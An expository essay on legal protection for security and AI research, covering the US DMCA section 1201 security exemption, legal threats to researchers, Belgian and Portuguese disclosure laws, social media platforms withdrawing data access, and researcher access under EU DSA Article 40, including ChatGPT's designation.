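The Librarian of Congress adopted a general exemption for security research in October 2015. It let researchers get past access controls in good faith without the software owner's permission. The first version was narrow. According to CircleID's *DMCA Updated* (2016), it covered programs in devices "primarily designed for use by individual consumers." It also covered voting machines, cars and some medical devices, and most of it took effect a year later. Carmakers and medical device makers had opposed it.

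This was the sixth triennial rulemaking, and earlier ones had produced only narrow exemptions for security research, on copy-protected CDs and video games. So the refusal of the AI exemption in 2024, at the first attempt, doesn't show that the researchers' case was hopeless.

The 2018 rulemaking stopped limiting the exemption to particular kinds of devices. The changes expanded researchers' ability to test device and system software, according to *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* by TLPC, the University of Colorado law clinic that represented Felten and another computer scientist, Alex Halderman. But the new text required authorization to test computers the researcher had not acquired, a condition that supporters of the AI exemption later copied.

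Rapid7 (2021) says the Copyright Office also agreed in 2018 that researchers should not be liable for what other people do with their results. Supporters of an exemption used to have to make their case from scratch every three years, but by 2018 the Office presumed that it would renew existing exemptions (Rapid7, 2018). In 2021 the Office dropped the condition that researchers comply with every other law.

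The U.S. Copyright Office now intends to renew the security exemption until October 2030. Under its streamlined process, an exemption that meets "meaningful opposition" has to go through the full rulemaking again. The Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions in 2026 and found such opposition only to the exemption for repairing medical devices. Companies that once fought the security exemption, or at least feared it, apparently now accept it.

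### Threats that continued

The people who asked for renewal say they still need protection. In August, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, computer security professors who were among the exemption's original supporters, filed a sworn *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026). They stated that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting systems during the previous three years. They also knew of software makers that had threatened journalists for reporting on security research.

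Petitioners have an interest in saying that threats continue, and Blaze and Bellovin did not name the companies, but other evidence supports their claim. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists about threats they had received because of their work. Half reported at least one legal threat, although most did not retract or change their work in response. The survey was a pilot, and people who have been threatened may be more likely to answer it, so half is probably not a good estimate for the whole field.

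Park and Thomas (2026) studied the same problem in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post on the Disclose.io blog, as well as lawyers and others who had together helped thousands more. In an article for Lawfare, they called legal risks "serious and commonplace" and said they had found clear evidence that these risks shape what researchers do. One participant said a career in security requires taking some risk because "there's just not enough legal certainty."

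Interviews can't show how often researchers drop projects because of legal fears, but they can reach people who did so and therefore published nothing. Supporters of the AI exemption lacked evidence from such people in 2024. A similar study of AI testers could help them if the interviewers asked which law each person feared.

The continuing threats also show that an exemption doesn't deter every company, though it can change the outcome. At the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacker conference, participants take apart voting machines and look for flaws. Blaze and Bellovin say its organizers intend to keep running it if the exemption is renewed. A lawyer for the event can answer a section 1201 threat by citing a regulation, while a lawyer for someone testing a chatbot can cite only Perlmutter's opinion.

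This comparison with AI fails on access. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Specter, 2026) describes research on voting machines, smartphones, home routers and printers. Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, can buy a printer and keep testing it after the manufacturer has refused to help, because the manufacturer can't take it back. A chatbot's operator can close a researcher's account within hours, so the same exemption would be worth much less to an AI researcher.

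### Did protection produce company channels?

Companies opened many more channels for security reports while this exemption was being adopted and widened. The exemption may have encouraged them to do so. If researchers can lawfully examine a product without asking its maker, the maker has good reason to give them a way to report flaws, so that it hears about the flaws before the public does.

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its websites in 2010, and Facebook started a similar program in 2011, years before the general exemption. Much of the early growth in these programs also involved websites and other hosted services, where the exemption offered little or no help. The companies seem to have opened these channels because outsiders were finding useful bugs, and AI companies could do the same without a change in the law.

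Device makers are a better test because the exemption directly affected them, and they were slow to adopt public policies for receiving vulnerability reports. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found in 2018 that only about 10 percent of the makers of connected consumer products it examined had one. By 2022 the figure had risen to about 27 percent. The exemption may have contributed to the rise, but customers, insurers and governments were also pressing for better security. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of such products to publish a contact point for vulnerability reports. No comparable group of American device makers operated without the exemption, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the other pressures.

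Governments also opened their own channels. The Defense Department's first bug bounty, in 2016, produced 138 valid reports. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies that included a commitment not to recommend legal action over good-faith research. This made a channel mandatory for those agencies, whereas Reed believed industry could solve the problem through better communication.

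Channels between researchers and companies do not seem to have made legal protection unnecessary. If they had, threats against researchers should have become rare by 2026, and the surveys and interviews suggest they haven't. CISA was still publishing guidance in July 2026 to help software makers and online services work with researchers, as Specter's petition mentions. A company with a good disclosure program is unlikely to threaten people who use it, so the exemption matters for testing other companies' systems and for work that a program's rules leave out.

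The history of computer security at least weakens the fear that legal protection would make researchers stop talking to companies. Security researchers continued to report flaws to manufacturers during a decade of legal protection. They usually have to report a flaw if they want the manufacturer to fix it.

### Protection in return for a report

Some countries have made that report a condition of legal protection. Belgium introduced such a rule in 2023 and revised it in 2024. Someone who finds a vulnerability without the organization's permission can avoid liability for certain hacking offenses if they meet several conditions. They must have no intent to harm or defraud, and do no more than is necessary to show that the vulnerability exists. They must also send a short notice to the organization and to Belgium's national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of finding it, and a full report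 within 72 hours.

Portugal's cybercrime law, as amended in December 2025, requires researchers to promptly report what they find to the system's owner or operator and to the national cybersecurity center. They may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings. The law also rules out methods such as phishing, installing malware and deliberately disrupting a service. Within ten days of the repair, researchers must delete any data they obtained.

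Both laws require contact but do not give the company a veto. If nobody reads the message, the researcher is still protected, and a public body has a copy. The laws would therefore have met Longpre's complaint about the unanswered email, but only partly satisfied Reed, who wanted companies to know who was testing them during the test. A report afterwards can't prevent a false alarm, although it helps a prosecutor tell a researcher from an attacker, since few attackers would report what they did to the government.

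The Belgian rule limits researchers' independence because they need the national center's consent before they publish a vulnerability. A public body has less reason than a company to hide an embarrassing flaw, but it can still delay publication. Researchers who want to criticize the government's own systems may not be very reassured that a public body makes the decision.

Neither law would fit a study of biased loan advice without changes, since both protect people who look for vulnerabilities, not bias. A 24-hour deadline also makes little sense for a statistical finding, because a difference that appears after 200 of 500 questions may disappear by the end. A version for AI testing could count the deadline from the end of the analysis and let the researcher publish after a fixed period without anyone's consent.

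These laws mainly deal with criminal liability for hacking. A company might still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their account.

### How social media companies withdrew access

Social media researchers face an obstacle more like the one AI testers face, because the information they need is on a company's servers. Three disputes show different ways companies can end access.

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook's public ad library left out much of this targeting information. In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to stop, saying the extension broke its terms against automated data collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which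 also cut off their access to its ad library tools and CrowdTangle.

Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later, an official at the commission wrote to the company that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then the researchers had been in contact with the right people at Facebook for months, but the company had said no and offered them a different set of data.

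CrowdTangle was a tool that showed which public posts were attracting the most attention on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it for free. Some of them used it to show how well partisan and misleading posts were doing. The company disputed these findings and clearly disliked them. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, the company, now called Meta, closed CrowdTangle. It offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, but most news organizations could not use it. Hundreds of studies had depended on CrowdTangle, and Meta was able to withdraw it without anyone having broken a rule.

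In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hateful posts. X said the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. It sued for breach of contract over the group's automated collection of posts, and under the federal hacking law over its use of another organization's login to reach data about X. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech," and X appealed.

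X did not bring a section 1201 claim, so an exemption would have made no difference. This supports Englund's point that researchers may fear contracts more than copyright law. The group was also lucky in where it was sued, because the judge relied partly on a California law against lawsuits meant to silence speech, and not every state has such a law.

All three cases involved data about what people had seen, posted or clicked on, and some of those people had not agreed to take part. The companies could therefore object on privacy grounds, but that objection is much weaker against someone who asks a chatbot about invented borrowers. The Ad Observatory is the closest of the three to AI testing, because its volunteers recorded what the company's system showed them. But they observed the system in ordinary use, whereas an AI tester usually has to choose the inputs and may try to defeat the safeguards.

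### The European right of access

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that data access used to depend on companies' voluntary initiatives, which "resulted in limited research possibilities." The European Union responded with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. The article applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

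Article 40 provides two routes, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Public posts, through a content library | Records that only the company holds |
| **Who receives the application** | The company | A national regulator |
| **Who decides** | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator where the company is based |
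| **Purpose** | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them |
| **Available since** | 2023 | October 2025 |

A researcher who wants non-public data must meet seven conditions, including affiliation with a research organization, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would create a serious security problem or expose confidential information. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a researcher who breaks the terms of access can lose it.

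Goanta and Iamnitchi were among the first to try this route, and they describe their attempt in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). On the day the portal opened, their team of three from two Dutch universities requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator refused them in February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven conditions.

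They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, although they worked full time at universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, expecting Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and the case fell under Irish law. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warned that such officials are often preoccupied with "legal liability and risk-aversion."

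Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about seven a month. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official said on May 20 that nobody had yet obtained access. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still had not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

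One account conflicts with this. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), written less than two weeks earlier, says that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. It mentions this only in passing, and may mean that the group had applied. Even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, very few people had obtained it in almost a year.

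Requests made under a legal right can therefore get held up just as requests to a company can. Researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one, and most of these applications go to the same regulator in Ireland. They must also justify requests for data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that people without earlier access may not know enough to say precisely what they need. Companies are supposed to publish catalogs of their data, but Weller called these superficial.

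Some of the delay is reasonable because the data may include private behavior or material that users have reported. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that access to it needs strict safeguards. Sending a few hundred questions to a public chatbot does not require seven conditions and an 80-day review. A government that copied this procedure for ordinary AI testing would probably make the work harder.

### What enforcement changed

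The public-data route looks more like Reed's proposal because the researcher writes to the company, but here the company can be fined for a bad answer. Companies have still responded very differently. X rejected about three quarters of its applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog, though the two may have received applications of different quality.

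*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) explains that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly and set tight limits on how much data they could collect. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that the Commission found X had limited staff for handling requests. Longpre had suspected that AI companies were short of staff too. The Commission could treat the shortage as part of a violation, whereas an American researcher can only ask the company again.

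The Commission also decided that X could not use its contract to ban eligible researchers from scraping public data. For researchers whose main fear is a contract claim or a ban, this is more useful than a section 1201 exemption would be.

X submitted a plan to comply, and the Commission accepted it in July 2026. Eunews reports that X is to assess requests faster, provide data free of charge and change the terms that barred collection. X has six months to make these changes. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. So researchers may wait until early 2027 for X to properly honor a right that dates from 2023. Reed was right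 that a willing company can move faster than a government.

Social media companies have sometimes volunteered access to their data, as with CrowdTangle, and the European Commission says its rules for non-public data build on practices that companies had set up voluntarily. Samuel's statement in *X's Data Access Remedies* that "no platform has ever volunteered this access" is therefore slightly overstated. But companies also took access away when they liked, and Article 40 makes that harder.

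### ChatGPT under the same law

This comparison became less hypothetical on August 31, 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The duties that follow, including access for researchers, begin to apply in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think it is unsettled how far the duties apply to the ordinary chat function, which can answer without searching the web.

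A researcher could use Article 40 to ask OpenAI for records that no outside test can produce, such as those showing how often ChatGPT's search answers send people with money problems to expensive lenders. The subject might qualify because discrimination can count as a systemic risk. Researchers do not have to be based in the EU, so Longpre's lab at MIT could apply as long as the study concerned risks in the EU.

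Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it does not clearly let them open a second account or try to defeat a guardrail. It is also unclear which of a chatbot's answers are "publicly accessible", since the chatbot writes each one for a single user. Researchers might argue that if X can't ban scraping by contract, OpenAI can't ban automated questions, but the Commission has not decided that. Article 40 would not apply to a bank's loan chatbot at all unless the chatbot had 45 million monthly users in the EU.
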